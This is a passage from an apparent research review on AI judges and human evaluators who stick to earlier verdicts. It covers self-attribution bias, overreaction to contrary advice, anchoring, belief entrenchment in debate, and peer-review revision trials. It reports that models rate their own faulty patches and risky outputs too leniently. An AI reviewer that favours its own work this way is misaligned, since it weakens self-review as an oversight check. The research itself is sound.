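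The researchers tested each of 2,000 questions with all 36 combinations. They also rescaled the model's probabilities to match how often it was right, so the probabilities could serve as a measure of confidence.

Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when that answer was hidden from it and in 13.1% when it was visible. When advice contradicted the first answer, those rates rose to 85.0% and 39.2%. Without advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer, but it changed a hidden one about 12% of the time, judging by the averages. The changes made without advice are mostly noise, because the model picks its answers partly at random, so avoiding them does no harm.

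The effect on confidence is harder to justify. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to take it from 70% to 91%. But the answer came from the same model reading the same question, so Gemma was counting the same evidence twice. A rise in confidence would be easier to justify if an AI judge's first verdict rested on work it could no longer see, such as a chain of thought that the developer had since removed.

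### Copying and other simple explanations

Gemma might have copied the letter from its earlier turn without looking at the question again. To check, Kumaran and colleagues used a task that Gemma always got right, picking the even number out of two. In some trials they replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma moved away from the displayed answer 74.5% of the time when that answer was wrong and 8.8% of the time when it was right, so the model was not blindly copying.

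Still, it kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of the trials, although some of these included advice that favoured the wrong number. The task was also so easy that any mistake was obvious. A model may check its earlier answer when the error is obvious but rely on it when the question is hard, as questions for an AI judge often are.

Another possibility is that models give more weight to text in the prompt than to knowledge they have to recall. The researchers therefore invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt alongside the model's answer. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when it could see that answer and 33.2% when it was hidden. Much of the original bias remained. The researchers report no significant difference from it in the main text, but in an appendix figure caption they describe the new bias as significantly smaller.

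In a final test, Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer about equally often whether it could see that answer (33.2%) or not (31.3%). They conclude that the model sticks to an answer because the answer is its own, and compare this to choice-supportive bias in people.

### Stubborn and easily swayed

The same experiment also shows that Gemma gave in too easily when another model disagreed. Suppose it has confidence p in its first answer, and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the first answer is right become:

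p / (1 − p) × (1 − a) / a

These odds fall below even only if p is smaller than a. An ideal observer would therefore switch only when the adviser is more likely to be right than it is. Gemma, with its first answer hidden, switched at much higher levels of confidence:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
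| 60% | 60% confidence | 92% confidence |
| 70% | 70% confidence | 96% confidence |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss on these questions, so its opinion should have changed nothing.

On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have. For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should drop to 63% and it should keep its answer. If it overreacts by a factor of 2.58, its confidence drops to about 37% and it switches. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only about 10% too far. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this is not ordinary sycophancy, because a sycophantic model would also overreact to agreement.

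Gemma overreacted to opposing advice even when it could see its first answer. After the researchers subtracted the boost in confidence from seeing that answer, the advice still counted for twice what it should have. A judge can therefore be both stubborn and easily swayed, because seeing its own answer raises its confidence without evidence, and an objection then lowers it too much.

These errors can offset each other, so that neither is noticed. When Gemma 3 27B, a larger version, saw both its answer and opposing advice, its final confidence was on average within one percentage point of the ideal. When its answer was hidden, its confidence after the same advice was 34 points too low. A developer who tested only the first format would think the model weighed criticism well. If she then hid the earlier verdict to stop the model from sticking to it, the model would give in to almost any critic.

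The balance between the two errors varies from model to model. This table shows how often each one changed its answer after opposing advice:

| Model | Answer hidden | Answer visible | Overreaction to opposing advice, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | Probabilities unavailable |

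When GPT-4o could see its earlier answer and received no advice, it changed that answer only 0.7% of the time. But when advice opposed the answer, it switched nearly as often with the answer visible as with it hidden. With the answer hidden and no advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers and was less confident than it should have been. The odd "xx" prompt may have contributed to this, which would exaggerate the effect of seeing the answer. The researchers also tested a small DeepSeek model but could not analyse its results because it did not follow advice sensibly enough.

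### Rating work from an earlier turn

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied how models rated work they had written themselves, such as code patches. This task is closer to AI oversight than answering quiz questions is. Developers use the same arrangement when they have a coding agent review its own changes before anyone merges them.

The researchers compared three formats for rating a patch. In the neutral format, the patch appeared in a user's message in a fresh context. In the same-turn format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch was in the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. The researchers could check the correctness ratings against the software's own tests. They chose programming problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, to get plenty of plausible but wrong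 patches.

The AUROC measures how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, it scored 0.99 in the neutral format, 0.92 in the previous-turn format, where the patch was in its earlier turn, and 0.89 in the same-turn format, where it wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. It therefore ranked about 1, 8 and 11 in 100 pairs wrongly, respectively. The scores fell mainly because GPT-5 gave faulty patches higher ratings, while its ratings for working patches rose less.

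When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, it scored 0.99 even when they appeared in its own turn. The bias in code ratings was generally strongest when a model rated its own work, and often disappeared when the work came from another model. The format alone cannot explain this difference, and neither can a preference for familiar style, since GPT-5 rated the same patches accurately in the neutral format. A model may recognise its own text when that text appears in its own turn. If so, it does not necessarily report this, since most models in the prefilling experiments rarely objected to text that other models had written for them.

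Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All of them showed the bias, but not in every task. In the safety tests, models also tended to rate their own risky outputs as less risky. This effect was weaker, and sometimes reversed, for texts they had not written.

A developer who tests an AI judge on a fixed set of examples would miss most of this bias. The judge could look nearly perfect on other models' work but do noticeably worse on its own. The same may be true when a judge reviews its earlier verdicts, since it also wrote those in an earlier turn. But GPT-5 was rating patches it had written, whereas an AI judge usually starts by rating someone else's work. Neither study tested a judge that gives a reasoned verdict on another model's output and then reviews that verdict.

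### Errors the model corrects only for others

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replied. In the other, the wrong answer stood at the start of the model's own reply, and the model carried on from there. The tasks ranged from trivial sums to long mathematical solutions. Tsui then compared how often the model reached the right answer in each case:

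blind spot = 1 − (success after its own error ÷ success after the user's error)

If a model recovers from 60% of errors when they appear in the user's message and 21% of the same errors when they appear in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 21/60, or 65%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

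These models could fix many of the errors they let pass. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui blames the training data, in which the example answers are polished and almost never contain a correction. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples, many with errors and corrections, cut its blind spot by 76.0%.

The comparison exaggerates how strongly a model tends to stick to its own answers. A model responds to a user's message after it has ended, but to correct its own reply partway through, it has to break off without being asked to check. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of whose turn it is from the effect of being mid-reply. An AI judge that reviews its verdict in a new turn is in a better position, because the new message at least gives it a chance to reconsider.

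The errors were also planted. When Tsui presented real mistakes, which models had made and left uncorrected, as part of a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have been unable to recognise most of the rest. Moving an AI judge's mistaken verdict out of its own turn would therefore probably help it correct a modest share of its errors rather than two thirds.

### Where the answer stands and whose it is

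The first two studies seem to disagree about whether it helps to tell a model who wrote something. Kumaran and colleagues removed the bias by attributing the answer to another model. Khullar and colleagues tried prompts that attributed a patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody, and the average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. But the two groups changed the attribution in different places:

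| Study | Where the answer stood | Stated source | Did the model favour it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | Model's own turn | The model itself | Yes |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Model's own turn | Another model | No |
| Khullar and colleagues | Model's own turn | Not stated | Yes, mainly if it had written it |
| Khullar and colleagues | User's message | The model itself | Hardly |
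| Khullar and colleagues | User's message | Another model | Hardly |

In the second row, the published prompt changes only the user's message, so the answer apparently stayed in the model's own turn.

Both results make sense if a model treats an answer as its own based on where the answer appears in the conversation. It would then accept an answer in its own turn as its own unless the user says otherwise, but not an answer in the user's message, even if the message adds "you wrote this".

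Other evidence suggests that position matters. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how confident they were in an answer, placing it in either the model's turn or the user's and keeping the prompts otherwise identical. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced overconfidence and brought stated confidence up to 26% closer to actual accuracy. Tsui found a related difference in the activations of two small models. Shifting these activations towards the pattern that the user's turn normally produces made the models correct more of their own errors, although the text stayed the same.

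But the studies differ in other ways too. The prompt that attributed the answer to another model also described that model's accuracy as unknown, which is a reason to give its answer little weight. And Gemma's answers were single letters, which don't show who wrote them, whereas a model might recognise its own code regardless of the attribution in the prompt. Settling the matter would require testing the same patch in each position with each attribution.

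In one experiment, models favoured the chosen candidate more when told the choice was theirs, even though their earlier answer did not appear as their own turn in the conversation. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025), had language models choose between two candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits. The models were then given the decision and asked to interpret the neutral traits, and GPT-4o scored how favourable each interpretation was, from −5 to 5. With the words "was chosen", the chosen candidate scored 2.3 and the rejected one −1.6. With "was chosen by you", the scores were 3.5 and −2.3, so the gap grew from 3.9 to 5.8 points. The researchers tested whether there was a gap under each wording, but not whether it grew by more than chance.

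Most of the 19 models favoured the chosen candidate, as did 284 university-educated people who did the same task. But this design has the same weakness that Chen and Risen found in the older experiments on people. The traits were assigned at random, but the model received them before it chose. If it already favoured one of the supposedly neutral traits, it could choose a candidate because of that trait and later describe the trait favourably, even if the choice had changed nothing. Kumaran's design avoids this by comparing what happens after the same first answer when the model can see that answer and when it can't.

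### When the earlier verdict belongs to nobody

An earlier verdict can influence an AI judge even if the prompt does not present it as the judge's own. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers chose at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with this information than without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell the most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

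A judge could reasonably take a failed first attempt as a sign of a weak text, since nobody told it that the score was random. The second experiment is more worrying because people had already determined the right labels. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that an older system had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of the mistakes when it saw only the message, but 11.3% when it also saw the old label. Calling the task a revision without showing the label made almost no difference (23.0%). This suggests that the label caused the drop, although the version with the label also included an attempt number.

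The researchers also attached wrong labels to messages that the older system had classified correctly. GPT-4.1 got 167 of these right on its own, but switched 17 of them to the wrong label when shown it.

A difference in what the models were told may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that Gemma was not drawn to another model's answer. Gemma was told that the answer came from a model of unknown accuracy, while GPT-4.1 saw the old label as part of the official record and had no particular reason to doubt it. An AI judge may therefore repeat an earlier verdict because it treats the verdict as its own or because it relies on whatever the record contains. Removing the judge's name from the verdict would address only the first reason.

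### Reasoning and newer models

More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do in one of their tests and found no consistent reduction. The reasoning model o1-preview stuck to its earlier answers, when it could see them, about as much as Gemma did. In a test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, the earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's rating of one text by 0.43 points, and by 0.63 points when the model was told to assess the text criterion by criterion.

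Reasoning did help in two other studies. Tsui found that reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some corrected their own errors more often than the user's. In *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the neutral-trait test with more options. The gap between chosen and rejected options was 5.3 points for GPT-4o, 5.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.5 for Qwen3-235B. Prompting the models to think step by step reduced GPT-4o's gap to 1.4 and DeepSeek-R1's to almost zero. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 2,500 examples cut its gap further, to 0.2. However, the examples closely resembled the test, so the training might not help with other kinds of judgement.

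The task may explain the difference. A model can find the error in a wrong sum by working through it again, and a clearly neutral trait is easy to recognise. An overall score leaves more room for judgement, and a model can reason at length without questioning its starting point. If that is right, an AI judge should reconsider a verdict more successfully when it can check a specific claim, such as whether water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, than when it must decide again whether an answer deserves a 7.

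The newest models in these comparisons of judgements are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the size of the bias in the leading models of late 2026 is unknown. So far, more capable models have not reliably shown less bias. In the scoring experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores moved further towards the earlier score than any other model's, while those of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models, hardly moved.

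## Debate judges who form a verdict before the debate ends

An AI judge that can see its earlier verdict tends to keep it, and a person may do the same with a verdict she remembers. In a debate, the judge can reach such a verdict after the first round, before hearing most of the arguments.

### How an early leaning could decide a debate

Suppose our annotator judges a debate about the pasta question, and the debater for answer B speaks first. The speech about thin air puts her at 75% for B, or odds of 3 to 1. The debater for A replies with an equally strong argument about the boiling point, which should take her back to 50%. But she now leans towards B, so she treats the reply as favouring A by only 2 to 1, and ends the round at 60%. If the next two rounds go the same way, her odds on B grow by half each time:

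1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 to 1, or 77%

B wins an evenly matched debate because its debater spoke first. People weighted evidence in this lopsided way when they judged moving dots.

Asking a judge for a probability after each round might strengthen her early leaning, because she then has a number on record to defend. It might also weaken that leaning, if she has to stop and compare the arguments before answering. Her leaning can also affect the debate itself. If she can ask questions, she may press only the side she doubts, and if she decides when the debate ends, she may stop as soon as she feels sure.

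Order effects can look like an early verdict. A judge may favour the first speech because it is the easiest to remember, or the last because it is the freshest, without having taken a side partway through. Swapping the order of the speeches cancels much of this bias on average, but it does not reveal the cause. Our annotator would have sided with A if A had gone first, and so would a judge who remembers opening speeches best. To tell the two apart, an experimenter would have to keep the order fixed and vary whether the judge states a view between speeches. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker when debaters take turns.

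A judge may also defer to an AI because she thinks it knows more than she does. When two AI debaters disagree, she cannot decide by deferring unless she knows which answer the AI would have given without an assigned side.

Courts have long worried about early verdicts. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, point out that a judge who decides before hearing all the parties cannot give a fair hearing. They also describe the opposite fault, a judge who always agrees with whoever spoke last. A good test of debate judges should detect both faults.

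### A test for predictable changes of mind

A judge who moves from 80% to 90% confidence in one side may be stubborn, or may have just heard a good argument. We cannot tell which from one case, but across many cases, nobody should be able to predict the direction of a rational judge's next change of mind from her current confidence.

Suppose she is 80% sure of A and expects the next speech to make her 90% sure. Then she already has reason to be 90% sure, and should say so now. What she can reasonably expect is a small rise most of the time and a large fall occasionally. For example, an 80% chance of rising to 90% and a 20% chance of falling to 40% cancel out:

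0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0 points

Statisticians call this the martingale property. If b is the judge's current probability and Δb is the next change in it, the property is:

E[Δb | b = p] = 0, for every p from 0 to 1

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this rule into a measurement. They take a judge's probabilities on many questions and fit a straight line that predicts each update from the probability before it (the prior). The Martingale Score M is the slope of that line:

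M = Σ(Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) / Σ(bᵢ − mean b)²

A rational judge should score about zero. A positive score means the judge tends to move further towards the side it already favours, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. A negative score means it tends to back away from its current view.

Here is a judge with three questions:

| Prior | Next probability | Update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
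| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | +0.1 |

The average prior is 0.5 and the average update is 0, so:

M = [(−0.1)(−0.3) + (0)(0) + (0.1)(0.3)] / [0.09 + 0 + 0.09] = 0.06 / 0.18 ≈ 0.33

For every 10 points higher this judge starts, its update is 3.3 points higher. With only three questions, this could easily be chance, so the test requires many questions. It does not require the right answers, so it is useful for debates on questions that nobody can yet settle.

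However, a positive score does not prove that the judge resisted the other side's arguments. Suppose a cautious judge starts at 60% for the answer she favours when it is right 80% of the time, then learns the truth from every debate. When she starts at 60% for A, she ends at 80% on average, and when she starts at 40%, she ends at 20%. Her average shifts are +0.2 and −0.2, so her slope is 0.4 / 0.2 = 2, which is very large, although her only fault was too little confidence at the start. Overconfident first guesses lower the score. The score therefore can't separate how well a judge sets her first probability from how she treats later evidence.

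### Scores for reasoning alone and for debate

He et al. tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, each with three different system prompts. The models forecast events, considered opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a research paper. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o then read the text as an outside observer and estimated the probability of a "yes" after each step.

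With reasoning alone, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, and 48 of those differed significantly from zero. Averaging the published scores for each kind of question gives:

| Questions | Reasoning alone | Positive scores | Debate with a copy | Positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.04 | 18 of 18 | −0.01 | 6 of 18 |
| Opinions | 0.10 | 18 of 18 | 0.07 | 17 of 18 |
| Paper reviews | 0.06 | 15 of 18 | 0.14 | 18 of 18 |

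With a score of 0.10, an observer at 80% would on average move 3 points further towards "yes" at each step than one at 50%. These small differences can add up over a long chain of reasoning.

From a pooled analysis, He and colleagues conclude that debate reduces entrenchment. The average entrenchment scores support this for forecasts and, less clearly, for opinions, but on paper reviews the average for debate was more than twice that for reasoning alone. The debate scores are also less certain, as only 15 of the 54 differed significantly from zero (none for forecasts, four for opinions and 11 for paper reviews). Steps in a debate and steps of reasoning differ in length, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

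He et al. tested whether the Martingale Score was related to accuracy, which they measured with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower Brier scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. In forecasting, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. When models reasoned alone, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 to one slightly above. The link remained after they controlled for differences between models and prompts, but it is still a correlation between setups. They did not find the link for paper reviews, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as right answers.

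The debate version resembles debate judging because the observer updates its probability during the speeches. It wrote all its probabilities in a single reply, so it could see its earlier numbers when it wrote the later ones. But He and colleagues did not run a second observer without those numbers, so it is impossible to tell from the scores whether seeing them made a difference. The debaters may also have argued better for the side their model preferred. GPT-4o might often share that preference, in which case the speeches themselves would push it further towards its prior.

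### Noise that hides a stubborn judge

A reported probability is only a rough reading of what a judge thinks. If she is really at 70% but types 80%, and types 70% after the next speech, she appears to have backed away from her view although she never moved. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, show that such noise biases the Martingale Score downwards. The slip makes the prior too high and the following update too low, so the two seem negatively related. For a perfectly rational judge, the slope tends towards:

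−σ² / (V + σ²)

Here V is the variance of the judge's true probabilities across questions and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the standard deviation is 20 points for her true probabilities and 5 points for the noise, the slope is −25 / (400 + 25), or about −0.06. A judge whose true slope was +0.06 would then have a measured slope of about zero and look rational.

This kind of noise cannot explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found. If it affected them at all, it lowered them. It could also have hidden some entrenchment in the forecasting debates, where the average score was just below zero.

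Akke and colleagues remove the bias by using the probability from one step earlier:

corrected M = Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

The slip in the earlier report is unrelated to the slips in the next two, so it cannot create a false relationship between them. In a simulation of a rational agent, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the corrected one was 0.002. To use this correction in debates, the judge has to report at least three probabilities, such as one before the debate and one after each of the first two rounds. The correction also assumes that slips are independent, but a judge who remembers her last number, or sees it on the screen, may repeat a slip. This is the situation in which one would want to test for commitment.

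After correcting for noise, Akke and colleagues found that AI models changed their minds too much in response to new experimental results, the opposite of entrenchment. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemistry and biology experiments in batches and see the results after each batch. GPT-5-mini read the models' reasoning and estimated how likely each model thought each ingredient was to belong to the best recipe. The first batch of results changed the models' views about three times as much as later batches did.

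The two findings are compatible, because the models that He and colleagues tested reasoned without receiving any new data. If debaters quote from a text that the judge cannot read, each round gives her new facts, and the greater danger may be that she overreacts to the first ones. If they argue about facts she already knows, she may be more likely to stick to her early verdict. This is a guess from two studies with different tasks and models, but Carro and colleagues explain their own results in a similar way, suggesting that debate helps most when it gives the judge information she lacks.

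### People who guessed first and then asked an AI

If people defend whatever answer they first put on record, they should be reluctant to change it when an AI disagrees. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first chose between two possible answers and gave the probability that their choice was right. They then questioned an OpenAI model from 2023 for as long as they liked, and could revise their answer. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

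Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments that the AI had written, one for each answer.

People moved strongly towards the AI's answer, raising the probability they gave it from 53% to 81%. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the AI every time. Someone who knew only the AI's record, and nothing about the subject, would also have given its answer a 75% probability. The 81% is an average of log-odds, which is a little higher than a plain average of percentages, but there is no sign that people moved too little.

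This counts against the simple story that people cling to their first guess. It is weaker evidence against commitment in general, because the first guesses were barely better than chance and many participants had little reason to defend them. Every group also had to guess first, so the experiment could not have detected whether people who had never guessed would have moved even further.

Reading arguments for both answers made people follow the AI less. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave to the AI's answer by about 5 without the arguments (enough to move someone from 50% to 83%) and by about 2.9 with them (50% to 74%). Participants who read both arguments were right more often when the AI was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not clearly better (73% versus 69%), and their final probabilities had worse Brier scores (0.376 versus 0.329).

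Recchia and colleagues had predicted that the arguments would help people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones and follow it more selectively, but they found no clear evidence of this. The arguments seem to have made people more sceptical of the AI in general, which helps when it is wrong but hurts when it is right. Since both groups had already recorded a guess, the difference between them probably reflects how much people deferred to the AI more than how attached they were to their guess. The study did not test hearing both sides before giving any verdict. In a second study by the same team, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

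### What debate judges report between rounds

Experiments with human debate judges differ in when they ask for a view:

| Experiment | Before the debate | Between rounds | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues (2023) | Probability | Probability and comments | Probability |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs* (2024) | Nothing | Comments, in one version | Answer and confidence |
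| Rahman and colleagues (2025) | Answer and confidence | Questions to the debaters | Answer, confidence and reasons |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Answer and confidence | Nothing | Answer and confidence |

Only Michael and colleagues collected probabilities during the debate, and they did so from every judge. In 91% of debates, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%, so the judge had little initial position to defend. Judges also gained nothing by sticking to an earlier probability for consistency. Their pay did not depend on their score, and the score counted only the final probability, with a small deduction for each extra round.

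Judges were right in 84% of the debates between people. In a third of the mistakes, or about 5% of all debates, the judge had ended the debate too early, either after a single round or immediately after switching sides. Only stopping after one round fits the worry about early verdicts, because a judge who has just switched sides has abandoned her earlier view. In both cases, though, the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. The deduction for extra rounds may have encouraged judges to stop early.

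*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* compares debates with and without comments from the judge. This comparison would not isolate the effect of stating a verdict before the debate ends, because the comments need not include a verdict and they also change what the debaters say next.

In Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19 claims, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and judges changed their answer in about 26% of debates. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The published figures imply that judges abandoned the answer they had already recorded in 60% of the sessions where the consultant argued against it, compared with 14% of those where it argued in favour. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but judges gave up a correct answer about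 half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

In the debates, judges who began with a wrong answer corrected it 62% of the time if their initial confidence was low (up to 40 out of 100), but only 33% of the time if it was high (70 or more). Commitment to an early answer would produce this difference, but so would rational judgement, since a person with better grounds for her answer should need stronger arguments to drop it. The confident judges were not simply immovable, since they corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones (33% against 13%).

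In the human experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges who were less confident beforehand gained about four percentage points more, but this difference could be due to chance.

Researchers used a system prompt to give each AI judge a true or a false general belief about the debate topic. Some judges moved further towards the belief they were given. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. With a false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 17% to 6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. The prompt also told the judges to answer from the assigned perspective unless the debate gave them strong reasons to revise it, so some may have been following that instruction rather than defending a verdict.

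Debate experiments sometimes ask AI models for probabilities after every speech, but the models asked are not always the judges. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the debaters privately stated their chance of winning after each of their three speeches, while the AI judges gave one verdict on the finished debate.

No published study appears to have compared judges who state a verdict between rounds with judges who hear the same debate and do not. The debates that Michael and colleagues collected could show whether judges' updates are predictable, at least after the first round, when their probabilities have spread out. Finding out whether reporting those probabilities makes judges more stubborn would require a new experiment, in which one group reports a probability after every round of a fixed transcript and another reports only at the end. This would be easy to run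 with AI judges, because the same model can read the same transcript both ways.

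## Evaluators who revise a verdict after a critique

An evaluator who reads a critique may already have recorded a full verdict, whereas a debate judge may have only an early leaning when the second speech begins. Reviewers for academic conferences have been in the evaluator's position for years. They score a paper, read the authors' rebuttal, and may then revise their scores. Researchers have therefore studied revision after a critique mostly in peer review, where one group ran a randomised trial to test whether reviewers' first scores limit how far they revise them.

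### Why few changes prove little

Peer reviewers rarely change their scores. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, cite score changes in 9.8% of reviews at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2016 and 13% at the language processing conference ACL in 2018. Authors often complain that reviewers ignored a strong rebuttal. One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from an initial value and adjust it too little.

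But a reviewer who keeps her score may have read a weak rebuttal, or none. At NeurIPS 2016, reviewers took part in the discussion after the rebuttal for only 34% of reviews. Frequent score changes would not be reassuring either, because reviewers could be giving in to any objection.

Suppose our annotator gives the wrong pasta answer 8 out of 10, reads a critique that explains the boiling point, and lowers her score to 6. Whether that is far enough depends on what she would have given if she had read the answer and the critique together. Nobody can put her through both versions, so an experimenter has to divide people at random between them and compare the averages:

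share of the gap closed = (revised − first) / (all at once − first)

Suppose an evaluator lowers her score for an answer from 8 to 6 after reading a critique. If people who read the answer and critique together score the answer 4, she has closed only half the gap, (6 − 8) / (4 − 8), and is still anchored to her first score. If they score it 6, she has revised her score by the right amount.

### A trial with a broken chart

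Liu and colleagues made this comparison with 108 researchers, all computer science PhD students or graduates with a recent publication. During a half-hour video call, each participant reviewed the same invented paper, about a tool that flags untrustworthy products in online shops. The paper presented its main result in an animated chart. Half of the participants saw the full animation, in which the tool raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The others saw only the first frame, where the rating had reached just 2.23.

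The researchers had told everyone that the study was about new kinds of media in papers, and the review form asked for comments on animated figures. Participants with the frozen chart answered that they had seen none. The experimenter acted confused, secretly repaired the web page and asked them to reload it. They then went back to their own review and could edit any part of it, so their first scores were in front of them as they decided. The average scores were:

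| Score | First, with frozen chart | Revised | Group that saw only the working chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The chart most directly affected the "evaluation" score, which rated how well the paper's evidence supported its conclusions. By these averages, the reviewers closed about 75% of the gap in the overall score and slightly more than 100% of the gap in the evaluation score.

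For the formal test, Liu and colleagues compared every control score C with every revised score R:

A = (pairs with C > R + ½ × pairs with C = R) / all pairs

An A of 0.50 means that neither group tends to score higher, and anchoring would raise A above that. Before the repair, A was 0.59 for the overall score and 0.64 for the evaluation score. Afterwards it was 0.50 and 0.49, so the researchers found no significant anchoring.

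Of the 54 reviewers who had seen the frozen chart, 39 kept their overall score. Many of them had no reason to change it, because the working chart raised scores by only half a point on average and reviewers could change their scores only in whole points. Counting only the changes could therefore make reviewers seem more stubborn than they were.

### How far the result carries

The trial was too small to rule out anchoring in the overall score. Liu and colleagues had planned for a variance of about 1.5 between reviewers' scores, but it came out at 2.5 for the revised scores and 2.0 for the control group. With 54 people in each group, the standard error of the difference in means is:

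√((2.53 + 2.00) / 54) ≈ 0.29 points

A one-sided test would have had an 80% chance of detecting anchoring if the remaining difference were about 0.72 points, but the frozen chart had initially lowered the overall score by only 0.52. If reviewers had closed just half of that gap, a trial of this size would have detected the anchoring less than one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for A after revision runs from 0.40 to 0.61, which still includes the value of 0.59 from before the repair.

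The evaluation score is better evidence. The frozen chart clearly lowered it (p = 0.0096), and the upper end of the interval after revision is 0.59, below the original 0.64. Liu and colleagues had not preregistered an analysis of this score, but it is the one their manipulation targeted. Reviewers seem to have corrected the specific judgement that the frozen chart had distorted.

Another limit is that the reviewers had made no mistake. The researchers blamed the frozen chart on a technical error so that nobody would mark the paper down for its authors' carelessness. The reviewers had judged the frozen chart correctly and could change their scores without embarrassment. An evaluator who reads a critique of an AI output is often told that she overlooked something on the page. She also has to decide whether the critique is right, whereas nobody could dispute that the chart was now moving.

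The reviewers also had no audience. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may defend a first score more when other reviewers and the conference's organisers can see it. An annotator whose manager tracks how often she changes her mind would have a similar reason to keep her first verdict.

The trial is therefore good evidence against the idea that people automatically stick to any score they have written down, but it does not show how they behave when changing the score means admitting an error. In an exploratory analysis, the 13 least confident reviewers in the frozen-chart group gave final scores about half a point lower than their counterparts in the control group, while the confident reviewers' scores matched those of their counterparts exactly. If people mainly defend verdicts they feel sure of, we would expect the reverse, but with 13 people in each group the difference could easily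 be due to chance.

### What 74,000 conference reviews can show

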